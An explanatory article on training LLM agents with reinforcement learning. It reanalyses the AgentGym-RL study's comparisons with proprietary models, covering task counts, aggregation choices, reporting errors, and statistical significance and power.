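# Reinforcement learning for LLM agents in interactive environments: what benchmark comparisons with proprietary and open models can and cannot show

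## What is being compared when a trained agent is set against a frontier model?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Since about 2025, many research groups have used this method to train large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to browse websites, query search engines or play text games. The models they train are mostly small and free to download. Yet their papers often report that the small trained model matches or beats a much larger commercial one, sometimes a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. For example, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *AgentGym-RL* that their agents match or surpass commercial models on 27 tasks.

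### One task, turn by turn

In this literature, an agent is a language model run in a loop: it reads an observation, chooses an action and receives the next observation. The environment is the website, search tool or game it acts on. A turn is one action and the environment's response, and a trajectory is all the turns in one attempt. The harness is everything else around the model, including the prompt, tools, action format, memory, retries and stopping rule. Wolfe's *Agentic RL*, an overview for practitioners, describes a cycle in which the model writes a tool call, software executes it and adds the result to the model's text, and the harness then checks whether to stop.

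Xi and colleagues print a record of one such attempt in WebArena, a set of working copies of ordinary websites that a laboratory can host on its own machines. The instruction is to open the thread of a trending post on the forum "pittsburgh" and subscribe. The first observation is a text outline of the forum site's front page, with a number on each link, button and search box. The trained model clicks a link and gets a "Page not found" error (turn 1). It goes back (turn 2) and opens the list of forums (turn 3). Pittsburgh is not in the list, so the model uses the search box (turn 4) and clicks the first result, a post about moving there from Florida on a $100,000 home budget (turn 5). The new page has a Subscribe button showing no subscribers, and the model clicks it (turn 6). The button now shows one subscriber, and the model issues the stop action (turn 7). The scorer, which decides whether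 the agent completed the task, returns 1.

Before training, the same model started out better. By its second turn it had searched for "pittsburgh" and had the same post on the screen. It then left for an address it had guessed and clicked on a piece of plain text there from turn 4 to turn 15, with no effect. That used up the harness's interaction budget of 15 turns, and the model scored 0. The case suggests that training can improve a model's ability to get out of a dead end, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because Xi and colleagues chose it to illustrate a success. It also suggests that a score of 1 can be a coarse measure, since the trained model's only apparent reason for calling the post "trending" was that it came first in the search results.

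Web environments are either private copies of sites, like WebArena, or the live web. In a search environment, the model writes queries, reads the passages they return and gives a short answer to a question such as who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. The scorer typically checks the answer against a key. Games and simulated worlds run on fixed rules. In TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft's crafting system, the agent makes objects from ingredients, and in BabyAI it moves through a grid of rooms, opening doors and picking things up.

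### What the training maximises

Formally, the task is a partially observable Markov decision process. It begins with an instruction *u* and an environment in a state *s*, most of which the agent cannot see. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which the hidden state contains the complete game world, but after the action "go south" the agent receives only the line "You are in front of a garden". In the forum task, the hidden state includes the site's whole database, and the observation is one page of it. The policy, written π_θ, is the model with its weights θ (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). Given what the agent has seen so far, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action *a*. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns an observation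 *o*. After the last turn, the scorer gives the whole trajectory τ a reward r(τ) between 0 and 1.

The training objective is

J(θ) = E[r(τ)], with τ drawn from π_θ.

J(θ) is the average reward over all the trajectories the model might produce with its current weights, and training changes the weights to raise that average. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), gives a more general form, the expected sum of the rewards at every turn, with later rewards discounted. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, the sum of the rewards equals r(τ). The survey treats earlier chatbot training as the special case with a single turn, in which the model sees a prompt, writes one response and gets a score for it. With fifteen turns and one score at the end, it is much harder to tell which action deserved the credit.

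In many web environments, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward to train on WebArena tasks. J(θ) is then the model's success rate on the training tasks, meaning the share of attempts that the scorer counts as completed. The reported benchmark figure estimates the same quantity on new tasks, often from the same environment. The model has therefore been trained to increase nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Nobody outside the company knows in any detail what a commercial model was trained to increase.

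Most of these studies raise J(θ) with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which applied it to mathematics problems. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage, which measures how well it did relative to the group. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the forum task, the number Xi and colleagues sample for each web task, and only one succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. The update then makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely, within limits on how far one update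 may move the model. If three of the four had succeeded, each success would have got about +0.58 and the failure about −1.73. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discards such groups.

In the basic form of the method, every action in a trajectory gets the same advantage. The trained model's wrong first click in the forum task would have received +1.73, as would the six turns that followed. The credit given to useless actions averages out only over many attempts. A model that never succeeds gets no signal from success, so many teams first have the model imitate recorded trajectories before reinforcement learning starts. Wei and colleagues use 9,460 trajectories and Yang and colleagues use 412, while Xi and colleagues skip this stage. GRPO is also no longer universal. Wolfe notes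 that the developers of GLM-5.2 switched to PPO, an older algorithm, because very long trajectories fit badly into groups.

### Three kinds of opponent

A trained agent can be compared with its base model, other open-weight models, or proprietary models. The base model is the closest comparison because it is the same model before the reinforcement learning, though it may already have had general training in following instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines open-weight models as models whose weights are publicly available for download, so that other people can run them and train them further. Outsiders can use a proprietary model only through its owner's product or programming interface, and its size is usually secret.

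Yang and colleagues have all of these in one table. They trained a model of 4 billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight) to operate live websites from screenshots, and tested it on three sets of web tasks called WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop. Some of their rows, with the success rate averaged over the three:

| Model | Relation to the trained model | Turns allowed | Average success rate | Origin of the figure |
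|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | its base | 30 | 39.3% | own run |
| OpenWebRL-4B-SFT | base after imitation only | 30 | 52.0% | own run |
| OpenWebRL-4B | the trained model | 30 | 68.4% | own run |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking | larger open-weight model | 30 | 62.3% | own run |
| Fara-7B | open-weight web agent | 100 | 44.6% | earlier paper |
| GPT-5, reading pages as text | proprietary | 30 | 51.1% | earlier paper |
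| GPT-5, seeing labelled screenshots | proprietary | 100 | 65.8% | earlier paper |
| Gemini computer-use-preview | proprietary | 100 | 69.3% | earlier paper |

The trained model and its base differ only in their weights. They have the same architecture, number of parameters and budget of 30 turns, so the rise from 39.3% to 68.4% came from something in the training that Yang and colleagues describe. The row for imitation shows that 12.7 points of the gain came during that stage and 16.4 during reinforcement learning.

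When a trained agent is compared with another open-weight model, the two differ in weights and usually also in size and family (the line of models from one developer, with shared data and design). The 235-billion-parameter Qwen model is relatively close to the trained agent because it belongs to the same family, but it is nearly sixty times as large. It also generated the 412 trajectories that the smaller model was trained to imitate, and the smaller model scored 6.1 points higher. Researchers can download an open-weight model, run it in their own harness and give it the same number of turns, as Yang and colleagues did with the Qwen model. For Fara-7B, they instead copied a published figure from a test that allowed up to 100 turns.

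A trained agent differs from a proprietary model in almost every respect. GPT-5 appears twice in the table, with scores nearly 15 points apart. The two entries differ in harness and budget, not weights: the model saw different parts of each page and had a different number of turns. Yang and colleagues ran neither of them. *DeepStress* (2026), a test of search agents, handles this by comparing systems, each consisting of a model and its harness. It counts two OpenAI models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, as six systems. Other differences are undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on what they publish, found them most opaque about training data. They also disclosed little about computing power, least of all for the models that probably used the most of it. The reason a trained agent loses to such a system, or beats it, is therefore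 largely guesswork. *KnowGPO* (2026) reports an 8-billion-parameter search agent that matches open systems of 32 billion but trails Claude 4 Sonnet by 28.1 points on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. It attributes the gap to training data, model capacity and optimisation at the time of use, but the comparison cannot separate the three.

A proprietary model is also not necessarily a frontier model. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of agents in dialogue, includes four proprietary models. Three are small OpenAI models that are affordable to test at scale, and only Claude Opus 4.8 represents the frontier. A trained agent reported to beat proprietary models may therefore have beaten only the cheaper ones.

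### Three questions a reader may bring

Someone who works on training methods wants to know whether the training worked. The first three rows of the table are nearly sufficient for this, even without GPT-5. They would still need to check, for example, whether the gain is larger than chance would produce, but this is the right kind of comparison.

The same table is a poor guide to which model is more capable in general. Even on browser tasks, the ranking changes between benchmarks. The better of the two GPT-5 entries leads OpenWebRL-4B by 90.6% to 74.1% on WebVoyager but trails it by 49.1% to 64.0% on DeepShop. The table has no evidence about tasks outside the browser. Wei and colleagues report a similar result on 165 WebArena tasks, where training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 8.5% to 44.8%, above the 39.4% of OpenAI's o3. They suspect that models without such training do badly because they know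 too little about the structure of web pages and how websites usually work, not because they lack size or capability. Their evidence is that models of 3 and 8 billion parameters reach almost the same score, 20.0% and 20.6%, after imitation alone. If they are right, the lead over o3 reflects familiarity with websites more than ability. Xi and colleagues say that their agents do well in the settings they trained in, and list adapting to new environments and unfamiliar tools as work still to do. A test of general capability would need many kinds of task that neither side had practised, and the same harness for every model. *ToolTurns* meets the second condition by keeping the simulated user, the judge and the rest of the set-up fixed while nine models take turns as the agent, so that differences in score come from the model.

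Other readers want to know which system to use for a particular job. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) distinguishes this engineering question, which it calls downstream evaluation, from the scientific question of what makes models more accurate. Unequal harnesses are less of a problem here because a buyer gets the whole system. If a firm would deploy GPT-5 with labelled screenshots and 100 turns, the row for that setup is the relevant one. But the buyer also needs to know the cost per task, which success rates don't include. Yang and colleagues do report some of their agent's one-off costs, about 300 hours on Nvidia B200 chips for the main training run and about $545 in fees for the model that judged its attempts. According to *AI Agents That Matter*, running costs exceed such fixed costs by orders of magnitude for an agent in heavy use. The scores also depend on a paid browser service that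 solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, so a buyer without that service should expect more failures.

*AI Agents That Matter* uses NovelQA to show how far a sound scientific benchmark can mislead a buyer about cost. NovelQA tests whether models can answer questions about whole novels, and it gives the model all the questions about a book at once. Real users ask one at a time, so a system that reads the entire novel has to process it again for every question. A system that looks up only the relevant passages was about equally accurate. It cost half as much as the first system under the benchmark's procedure, and less than a twentieth as much when questions came one at a time.

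## What did the AgentGym-RL study find, and what goes into its overall score?

*AgentGym-RL* gives each model's success rate on 26 types of task, which is enough to work out how many tasks each model solved. Xi and colleagues at Fudan University, ByteDance and the Shanghai Innovation Institute posted the first version in September 2025. They published a revised version in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Their best agent has 7 billion parameters and averages 61.8% over five environments. OpenAI's o3, the strongest proprietary model in the comparison, averages 62.5%.

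### Two small models and five environments

Xi and colleagues started from two open-weight Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, both already trained to follow instructions. Their software runs each environment as a separate server, so the training program can collect trajectories from many copies in parallel. Some of the older environments needed repairs before they could run this way. TextCraft, for example, repeatedly copied the same list until it ran out of memory and training crashed.

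The five environments are WebArena, a search tool, TextCraft, BabyAI and SciWorld. SciWorld is a text simulator of school science in which the agent can measure temperatures, wire circuits and mix chemicals. One task is to find out whether sodium chloride (table salt) conducts electricity, and to put it in a yellow box if it does and a purple box if it doesn't.

The study used about half of WebArena's 812 tasks. Xi and colleagues dropped tasks that add, change or delete content on the websites, so that many attempts could run in parallel. They split the rest into 372 for training and 50 for testing, so their WebArena scores are not comparable with scores on the full benchmark. The search test has 400 questions from seven public collections. Some collections consist mostly of questions about a single fact, while others, such as MuSiQue and Bamboogle, have questions that take two or more lookups,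 each depending on the one before.

| Environment | Test tasks | Turn limit in the three training stages | Turn limit in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 50 | 8, 12, 15 | 15 |
| Search | 400 | 5, 8, 10 | 10 |
| TextCraft | 100 (inferred) | 10, 20, 30 | 20 |
| BabyAI | 90 (inferred) | 6, 13, 20 | 20 |
| SciWorld | 200 (inferred) | 10, 15, 20 | 20 |

The AgentGym-RL study compares its trained models with six proprietary models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash from Google, and Qwen-Max from Alibaba) and eleven open-weight ones, counting the two base models. The search comparison also includes Search-R1, an earlier pair of models that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. The test harness requires each model to write out some reasoning before every action, a format called ReAct.

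Xi and colleagues seem to have trained a separate copy of the 7B model for each environment, although they don't say so. Each environment has its own turn limits and training curve, and WebArena also has a lower learning rate and four attempts per task, where the others have eight. If so, the 7B model's 61.8% is the average of five specialists, each tested on the environment it was trained in, while o3's 62.5% comes from one general-purpose model.

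### Lengthening the trajectories in stages

A model that can take more turns can find out more about its environment. When Xi and colleagues raised the turn limit at test time in the search and SciWorld environments, every model tested did better, although the untrained ones soon levelled off. But long trajectories are hard to learn from. When they trained a model in the search environment with a fixed limit of ten turns, the average reward rose quickly and then collapsed as the model fell into repetitive and useless actions. With a limit of five, training was stable but the reward stopped improving.

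Their remedy, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit and raises it. The objective J(θ) is still the average reward over the model's trajectories, but in stage *t* a trajectory can have at most *h_t* turns, with

h₁ < h₂ < h₃.

In WebArena, the turn limit starts at 8, then rises to 12 after 80 weight updates and to 15 after another 80. The model is meant to learn to do simple tasks efficiently before it gets more turns to explore. The method as described allows adaptive increments, but every schedule in the experiments is fixed in advance.

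Xi and colleagues illustrate the two failures with attempts at TextCraft tasks. A model trained only on short trajectories had to make an iron chestplate. It treated mining iron ore as necessary, though the task didn't require it, and overlooked ingredients it could have picked up directly. A model trained on long trajectories from the start had to make mossy stone bricks but tried to make mossy cobblestone instead. The staged model completed both tasks.

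Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for about 30 points of the staged model's gain over its base, and staging for about 4. The study includes a second 7B model, trained from the same base with a fixed limit. Averaged over the five environments, the base scores 27.7%, the fixed-limit model 57.5% and the staged model, called ScalingInter-7B, 61.8%. In WebArena, the staged model completes two more tasks out of 50 than the fixed-limit one. The exact schedule seems to matter little, since seven variants scored between 36.8% and 39.1% on search, all above the fixed-limit model's 34.0%.

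The training algorithm matters much more. REINFORCE++ compares each attempt with the whole batch, rather than with other attempts at the same task as GRPO does. On search, GRPO raised the 3B model's score from 13.5% to 25.75%, while REINFORCE++ left it at 13.25%. On SciWorld, the staged 7B model scored 57.0% with GRPO, 25.7% with PPO and 26.1% with REINFORCE++. The last two figures don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 200, so the scoring may have differed. Even so, the SciWorld result looks sensitive to the choice of algorithm, and the overall score depends heavily on that result.

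### The scores

These are the success rates, in per cent, that Xi and colleagues print for their best model, its base and six of the opponents:

| Model | WebArena | Search | TextCraft | BabyAI | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScalingInter-7B | 26.0 | 38.25 | 91.0 | 96.67 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, its base | 9.76 | 18.75 | 42.0 | 66.67 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0 | 26.75 | 83.0 | 86.67 | 21.0 |
| o4-mini | 36.0 | 42.5 | 93.0 | 92.22 | 29.5 |
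| o3 | 34.0 | 49.5 | 93.0 | 94.44 | 41.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.0 | 36.5 | 94.0 | 87.77 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0 | 40.25 | 93.0 | 93.33 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.0 | 22.0 | 93.0 | 86.67 | 25.0 |

The gains over the base model are large in every environment, ranging from 16 points in WebArena to more than 55 in SciWorld, where the base model solved almost nothing. The 3B model improved too, from an average of 18.1% to 46.9%, with a fixed turn limit throughout. On search, ScalingInter-7B is well ahead of the 7B version of Search-R1, which scores 25.0%. Search-R1 was also trained to search, so this is a more demanding comparison than one with an untrained model of the same size.

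Xi and colleagues report that reinforcement learning helped most in the three simulated worlds, where the rules are clear and actions have direct effects. The gains were smaller in web navigation and search, which they attribute to harder tasks and noisier feedback.

ScalingInter-7B scores higher than o3 in BabyAI and SciWorld and lower in the other three environments. The two models differ little in TextCraft and BabyAI, since both score above 90%. o3 leads by 8 points in WebArena and about 11 in search, while ScalingInter-7B leads by 15.5 in SciWorld.

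ScalingInter-7B and o3 each lead on different parts of the same environment. In search, ScalingInter-7B has the highest score of any model on the Natural Questions collection, 52% against 28% for o3. On Bamboogle it scores 24% against o3's 74%, which is one question worse than its base model. In WebArena, most of o3's advantage comes from GitLab (a site for sharing code) and the Reddit-style forum, where it solves eight tasks out of ten and ScalingInter-7B solves two. On the tasks that involve managing an online shop's content, o3 solves none of 15 and ScalingInter-7B solves four. That zero is odd given o3's results on GitLab and the forum, and the harness may not have suited o3.

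### From percentages to task counts

A percentage printed to two decimals is often enough to work out how many tasks it is based on. TextCraft sorts its tasks by depth, the number of levels of crafting needed to make the object. At depth 1, the models' scores include 35.48%, 80.65% and 93.55%, which are 11, 25 and 29 out of 31. No smaller number of tasks fits all three. The same reasoning gives 41 tasks at depth 2, 25 at depth 3 and 3 at depth 4, for a total of 100. As a check, ScalingInter-7B's percentages at the four depths convert to 31 + 40 + 19 + 1 = 91 completed tasks, which matches its printed overall score of 91.00%.

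The smallest task counts that fit the percentages give 90 BabyAI tasks, with 55 of one type, 15 of another and 5 in each of four others. For SciWorld they give 200 tasks, with 53 on measurement, 83 on conductivity, 44 on finding something, 5 on mixing chemicals and 15 on lifespans. The same method gives 50 tasks for WebArena and 400 for search, which match the totals Xi and colleagues state in their appendix. The totals for BabyAI, SciWorld and TextCraft are inferred, and any multiple of them would fit the percentages equally well. For instance, TextCraft could have 200 tasks instead of 100, with every count doubled.

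Some differences look less impressive when counted in tasks. At depth 4 in TextCraft, ScalingInter-7B scores 33.33% and o3 scores zero, but there are only three tasks at that depth, so the difference is one task. Xi and colleagues note that only a few models score anything there and call ScalingInter-7B's result a sign of unique robustness, but Gemini-2.5-Pro and two off-the-shelf Qwen3 models also solved one task.

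Recounting also reveals errors. The base model's 9.76% in WebArena is 4 tasks out of 41, while every other model's score fits 50, so nine of its attempts are apparently missing. The correct score would be 8% if all nine failed and 26%, the same as the trained model's, if all nine succeeded. Nine successes are very unlikely for a model that solved 4 of the other 41 tasks, but the missing attempts still make the size of the WebArena gain less certain.

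The search totals for GPT-4o and Qwen-Max seem to be swapped. GPT-4o's seven search scores add up to 118 correct answers, or 29.5%, but its printed total is 26.75%. Qwen-Max's add up to 106, or 26.5%, but its printed total is 29.5%. A swap doesn't fully explain the figures, because 26.75% would be 107 correct answers. With the corrected search total, GPT-4o is closer to ScalingInter-7B but still almost 9 points behind.

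The paper's text also contains errors. In both the first version and the conference submission, Xi and colleagues write that every model scored zero on SciWorld's chemical-mixing tasks, and they take this as a sign of a general weakness in current language models. But in their table, seven of the twenty models score above zero. o3 and Llama-3.1-70B each solved two of the five tasks, and five other models solved one each. All three trained models did score zero, so the weakness seems to be more theirs than the field's, though five tasks are weak evidence. Xi and colleagues also give the search test's limit as 4 turns in the first version and 10 in the submission, yet the search scores are identical, so at least one of the stated limits must be wrong.

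### Several ways to make one number

The overall score is the plain mean of the five environment scores. For ScalingInter-7B,

(26.0 + 38.25 + 91.0 + 96.67 + 57.0) / 5 = 61.8,

and for o3,

(34.0 + 49.5 + 93.0 + 94.44 + 41.5) / 5 = 62.5.

The conference submission gives ScalingInter-7B an overall score of 61.8%. Xi and colleagues reported about 58.6% in the text of the first version, although its tables contain the same scores as the submission's. They may have read the wrong row, since 58.6% is the mean for o4-mini, or the text may have been older than the tables. The first version has other signs of older text, such as a WebArena score of 16% for the fixed-limit model, where the table has 22%. The submission corrects the WebArena score but still gives Llama-3.1-70B an average of 46.9%, where the tables give 48.5%. It also reports an average gain over the base of 33.65 points, where the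 tables give 34.0. None of these errors changes the order of the models.

o3's overall score is 0.7 points higher than ScalingInter-7B's. In a plain mean of five environments, one WebArena task is worth 0.4 points, because WebArena has 50 tasks and counts for a fifth of the total. Two more successes in WebArena would therefore have put ScalingInter-7B ahead. This comparison also doesn't account for how much the scores would vary by chance if someone repeated the test.

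Besides taking the mean, we can combine the results by pooling all 840 tasks and counting successes, which gives 458 for ScalingInter-7B and 476 for o3, or by averaging the scores for the 26 task types. The following table, in percentages, uses the corrected search total for GPT-4o and, for the base model, the 41 WebArena tasks that its score implies.

| Model | Mean of five environments | All tasks pooled | Mean of 26 task types | Mean without SciWorld |
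|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 67.7 |
| ScalingInter-7B | 61.8 | 54.5 | 57.8 | 63.0 |
| o4-mini | 58.6 | 50.4 | 54.8 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.8 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 51.8 | 42.6 | 47.6 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.5 | 37.7 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 39.2 | 44.9 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the base | 27.7 | 22.1 | 26.1 | 34.3 |

In the three columns that cover all five environments, ScalingInter-7B ranks second, behind o3. Without SciWorld, it falls to fourth, behind o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Most of the untrained models do badly in SciWorld. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solves 4.5% of the tasks there, compared with 93% in TextCraft.

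Leaving out a different environment can also put ScalingInter-7B ahead. Without WebArena, it leads o3 by 70.7 to 69.6, and without search, by 67.7 to 65.7. o3 stays slightly ahead without TextCraft or without BabyAI, so the leader on four environments depends on which one is left out.

None of these methods is neutral, because each requires a judgement about what should count equally. The plain mean treats environments as equal, so a single WebArena task weighs eight times as much as a search question. Pooling treats tasks as equal, which gives search 48% of the total and WebArena 6%, only because one test has 400 questions and the other has 50 tasks. Those test sizes reflect how the researchers assembled their tests, not how often anyone needs an agent to search or use a website. Averaging over task types gives the three hardest TextCraft tasks the same combined weight as 83 conductivity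 tasks.

The overall score depends on which environments the study includes. Three of the five are simulated worlds, where the training worked best, so simulated worlds make up 60% of the plain mean. If websites, search and simulated worlds each counted for a third instead, ScalingInter-7B would score 48.6% and o3 53.3%.

The same problem comes up within SciWorld. ScalingInter-7B solved 31 more tasks than o3, and conductivity tasks, the most common type, account for 25 of those. If the five task types counted equally, ScalingInter-7B's lead would shrink from 15.5 points to about 3.

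One can work out how much SciWorld has to count for ScalingInter-7B to come out on top. Let *w* be its share of the overall score, and let the other four environments divide the rest equally. ScalingInter-7B leads by 15.5 points in SciWorld and trails by an average of about 4.75 in the others, so it is ahead overall when

15.5*w* > 4.75(1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is above roughly 23.5%. The plain mean sets it at 20%, and it is hard to think of a principle that would make 20% right and 25% wrong. A buyer who knows what mix of work an agent will do could choose weights to match, but they would be weights for that buyer.

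A model that beats another in every environment also has the higher average score, however the environments are weighted. ScalingInter-7B beats its base model in every environment, and it beats GPT-4o by at least 8 points in each. That is a strong result on these tests for a model of 7 billion parameters.

The AgentGym-RL model's mean score is 10 points higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro's, but 8.9 of those points come from SciWorld. Gemini-2.5-Pro is slightly ahead in WebArena and TextCraft. The comparison therefore depends on Gemini's SciWorld score of 12.5%, which is lower than GPT-4o's, and would look quite different if a problem with the harness caused that score.

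### What "match or surpass" can mean

In the first abstract, Xi and colleagues claimed that their agents "match or surpass commercial models on 27 tasks". They apparently reached 27 by counting task types: five parts of WebArena, seven question collections, four depths in TextCraft, six types in BabyAI and five in SciWorld. The WebArena table combines GitLab and the forum in one column, so the total is 26 if each column counts as one task.

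As a claim about every type of task and every commercial model, this is false. In the 26 columns, ScalingInter-7B does as follows against three of the proprietary models:

| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 6 | 2 |

Counting columns, though, gives a win by one task the same weight as a win by twenty-five. Four of the eight wins against o3, including both in BabyAI, are by a single task, compared with only one of the eleven losses.

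Few readers of the abstract would take its claim in the much weaker sense that the trained model matches at least one of the six commercial models on each type of task. That weaker claim is true except on Bamboogle, where all six do better, but a model could meet this standard while losing to each commercial model on most of the tasks.

The best-supported reading is that ScalingInter-7B has a higher plain mean score than five of the six commercial models and falls just behind o3. In the final ICLR abstract, Xi and colleagues move closer to this reading by describing their agents as "on par with" commercial models like o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. That is a fair description of ScalingInter-7B's 61.8% against o3's 62.5%. They add that the agents "even surpass" such models across 27 tasks, but ScalingInter-7B outscores o3 in only two environments and not on average. On their conference slides, they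 claim a higher average success rate than GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which their tables support, and do not mention o3.

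## How large must a difference be before it means anything?

On the 50 WebArena tasks, the best AgentGym-RL agent solved 13 (26%) and GPT-4o solved 8 (16%). Xi and colleagues describe their agent as "significantly surpassing" GPT-4o there, which may be fair in the everyday sense of the word. But a difference is statistically significant only if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and two equally good models would differ by at least five of the 50 tasks more than 20% of the time.

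### Where chance comes in

The 50 tasks are a sample, and another 50 from the same websites would have been a little easier or harder. Results also vary between runs because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Training adds more randomness through the order of the tasks and the attempts the model happens to make. These random choices depend on a starting number called the seed, so training with a new seed produces a different model.

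If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its success rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

This is roughly how far the measured rate tends to be from the rate the model would have over an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For 13 tasks out of 50, it is 6.2 percentage points. For the difference between two models A and B, tested separately, it is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²).

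Dividing the difference by its standard error gives *z*. The difference is usually called significant if *z* is below −1.96 or above 1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when the models are equally good.

When the model attempts each task once, this formula covers the randomness of both the task sample and the run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance into these two parts. Suppose a model scores 50% on 100 tasks. The standard error is 5 points whether the model always solves the same 50 tasks or has an even chance on every task. In the first case all the uncertainty comes from which tasks the researchers drew, and in the second all of it comes from the run, so averaging repeated runs reduces the standard error only in the second. The formula does not cover the randomness of training.

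### Four comparisons from AgentGym-RL

The table applies the formula to four of the study's results. The BabyAI and SciWorld counts are the smallest that fit the printed percentages.

| Environment | Trained 7B agent | Opponent | Difference (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 13 of 50 | GPT-4o, 8 of 50 | +10.0 | 8.1 | −5.8 to +25.8 | 1.2 |
| BabyAI | 87 of 90 | o3, 85 of 90 | +2.2 | 3.1 | −3.8 to +8.2 | 0.7 |
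| SciWorld | 114 of 200 | o3, 83 of 200 | +15.5 | 4.9 | +5.8 to +25.2 | 3.1 |
| Search | 153 of 400 | o3, 198 of 400 | −11.3 | 3.5 | −18.1 to −4.4 | −3.2 |

The WebArena result is compatible with the trained agent being anywhere from 25 points better than GPT-4o to 5 points worse. In BabyAI, the trained agent has the highest score of any model, but it leads o3 by only two tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps in SciWorld and search, which go in opposite directions. Equally good models would produce a gap as large as the one in SciWorld about once in 600 tests, and one as large as the gap in search about once in 800.

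The SciWorld result applies less broadly than one would assume from its *z*, because the formula treats the 200 tasks as independent and 83 of them are variations on the conductivity task. On the other 117, the trained agent solves 68 and o3 solves 62, and *z* falls to 0.8. Wang notes that the analysis in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* also leaves out a correction for clusters of related questions, and that it could matter a lot.

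The same calculation for the overall score gives a standard error of about 2.4 points for the difference between the trained agent and o3, with more than half of the variance coming from the 50 WebArena tasks. o3's lead of 0.7 points is far too small to show a real difference, and the trained agent's 3.1-point lead over o4-mini is also too small (*z* = 1.3). The trained agent's lead over GPT-4o is about 14.6 points after correcting GPT-4o's search total, or roughly six standard errors.

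These figures don't show that the trained agent and o3 are equally good, because o3 could be anywhere from 5 points better overall to 4 points worse. In WebArena, where o3 solves 17 tasks and the trained agent solves 13, o3 could be anywhere from 26 points better to 10 points worse. Only a very large gap would show up in a small test, so it is easy to report that a small model "matches" a frontier model.

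### How many tasks it takes

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. To tell a success rate of 30% from one of 35% with that power and the usual 5% threshold, each model needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05²,

which is about 1,400 tasks if the two models are tested on separate samples. That is more than the full WebArena benchmark contains. With 50 tasks and an opponent at 16%, like GPT-4o, a trained agent would need a true success rate of about 40% to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

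Testing both models on the same tasks can reduce this number considerably. Some tasks are hard for every model, and if both face the same hard tasks, the difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. In Wang's notation,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the last term grows as the two models succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter. Two unrelated models with success rates of 30% and 35% would disagree on 44% of tasks. If they disagreed on only 15%, fewer than 500 tasks would be enough.

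Wang measured such differences for more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one attempt per question, the paired standard error of a difference is typically close to the standard error of a single model's score. Pairing alone therefore roughly halves the number of tasks needed to detect a given difference, and averaging over repeated attempts reduces it further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between typical models falls from 11 points without pairing to 8 with it, and to between 2 and 4 with both methods.

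AgentGym-RL tests its models on the same tasks, so the unpaired figures in the table may be too cautious. A paired test requires knowing which tasks each model solved, and AgentGym-RL reports only totals, but these are enough to work out the best and worst cases. In WebArena, the best case for the trained agent is that it solved all eight tasks GPT-4o solved and five more. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all five would favour the same model one time in 16, or 6.25%. Even the most favourable pairing is therefore not significant at the 5% level. In SciWorld and search, the worst case is that the two models solved entirely different tasks. The paired *z* would then be 2.2 in SciWorld and −2.4 in search, so both differences remain significant at the 5% level however the successes overlap.

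Task-by-task results would also show where a lead comes from. In one experiment from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, with a lead of 0.300 on one of them.

### Many columns, some of them tiny

AgentGym-RL reports results on 26 types of task, so a reader who looks for wins will find some. If we compare two equally good models in 26 independent tests at the 5% threshold, there is a 74% chance that at least one test shows a significant difference.

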